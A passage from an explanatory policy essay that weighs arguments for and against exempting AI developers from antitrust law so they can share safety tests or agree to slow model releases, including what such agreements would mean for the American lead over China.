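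Supporters of the bill include conservative groups such as the Heritage Foundation and AI safety groups such as Encode. Google was the only leading AI developer among the supporters quoted in Banks's announcement, and its representative said the bill would help companies work together on standards and benchmarks. Sunny Gandhi of Encode argued that developers would "lose the excuse for staying silent" once the legal risk was gone. That is a good reason to grant relief even if the fear of antitrust law is exaggerated, because relief would show which companies were unwilling to share for other reasons.

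Gail Slater, a former head of the Antitrust Division now at the think tank American Compass, also supports the bill. She acknowledged that rivals can harm competition by sharing information but thought the drafters had kept that risk small. An essay in Lawfare argues for similar protection, reasoning that competition already tempts developers to neglect safety, so even an unfounded fear of enforcement can do harm.

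### The case against an exemption

OpenAI's position that its safety talks with Anthropic and Google need no waiver may be compatible with Amodei's request. OpenAI was referring to existing safety discussions, while Amodei wanted companies to coordinate a slower pace.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was much more hostile, saying in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. In his view, regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption let the existing companies stop competing with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. According to the headline of Koenig's report, the Trump administration later called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build barriers around their business.

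Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a small group of companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with these companies, so it has an interest in opposing the waiver. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reported that some lawmakers and other small companies also feared that a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

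This criticism is stronger against some agreements than others. If only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paused for six months, Cohere would have that time to catch up. A pause would protect the leaders from Cohere only if Cohere had to obey it too, which could happen if regulators adopted the leaders' safety standard or if cloud companies enforced it by refusing to rent computing power. Ferguson's concern about combining regulation with an exemption is therefore reasonable, but it is a weak objection to relief that covers only the exchange of test methods and results.

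The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust specialists about an agreed slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber did not name the specialists or count their answers, so the result is only a rough sign of expert opinion.

One specialist said that industries had a long history of writing anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another opposed weighing lost competition against safety, because the antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it and accepting safety as an excuse could lead to excuses based on many other social goals. That specialist preferred guidance to a statute because agencies can change guidance more easily as the technology develops. A third said the government should regulate dangerous AI directly.

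Guidance makes sense for joint testing, where the law is already favorable and companies mainly need reassurance. Several groups that wrote to the agencies, including RAND and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, asked for it. But guidance cannot protect companies from private suits over an agreement to delay models. Anyone who wants companies to make such agreements has to support an exemption or a law that orders the delay.

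### Would relief protect the American lead?

Relief could help American developers compete with China by letting them share costs and prevent copying. The cost argument is weak. If three developers each spend $30 million building the same set of hacking tests, they could save $60 million in total by building it once. That saving is worthwhile but small compared with their other spending, and the 1984 act already covers this kind of joint work.

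The argument about copying is better. Schnabel and Crane cite forthcoming work by Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress on whether companies could rebuild some of the American lead by first releasing new models only to trusted partners. Chinese developers would then have to wait longer to copy the models. But if one company limits its release while another sells an equally good model to everyone, Chinese developers can copy the second company's model. The plan works only if all the leading companies take part, and an agreement between them could be illegal per se.

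A delay's effect on the American lead depends on what the companies delay. Suppose American developers finish a new model five months before Chinese developers can match it, and normally release it immediately. The table shows the lead, measured by when each side finishes its model, if the Americans agree to a three-month delay.

| What the American companies delay | Chinese developers only copy | Chinese developers only do their own research |
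|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 months | 5 months |
| Development | 5 months | 2 months |

Chinese developers do both, so the true figures would lie between the two columns. Delaying release would not shorten the American lead in this example and might lengthen it, although American companies would lose three months of sales. Delaying development would shorten the lead unless Chinese companies depended entirely on copying. The China argument therefore supports agreements to limit early access to models much better than it supports a general slowdown.

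A pacing agreement also binds only the companies that sign it, and the bill would not require anyone to take part. Elon Musk's AI company, for instance, does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum. If a fourth American developer with an equally good model refused to join and released the model on time, the eight months in the table would fall back to five.

Foreign competition makes a slowdown by American AI companies less dangerous to customers but also less useful for safety. If Chinese models are nearly as good, American companies cannot exploit customers for long by holding back better ones, because customers can switch. However, the dangerous capabilities also arrive from China a few months later. If Chinese companies are far behind, an American slowdown can delay those capabilities for longer, but it also gives American companies more power over their customers.

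An American exemption would also not protect developers from competition law abroad. The European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen for agreeing to limit how well their diesels cleaned exhaust, and an agreement between American AI developers that delayed models in Europe could face a similar investigation.
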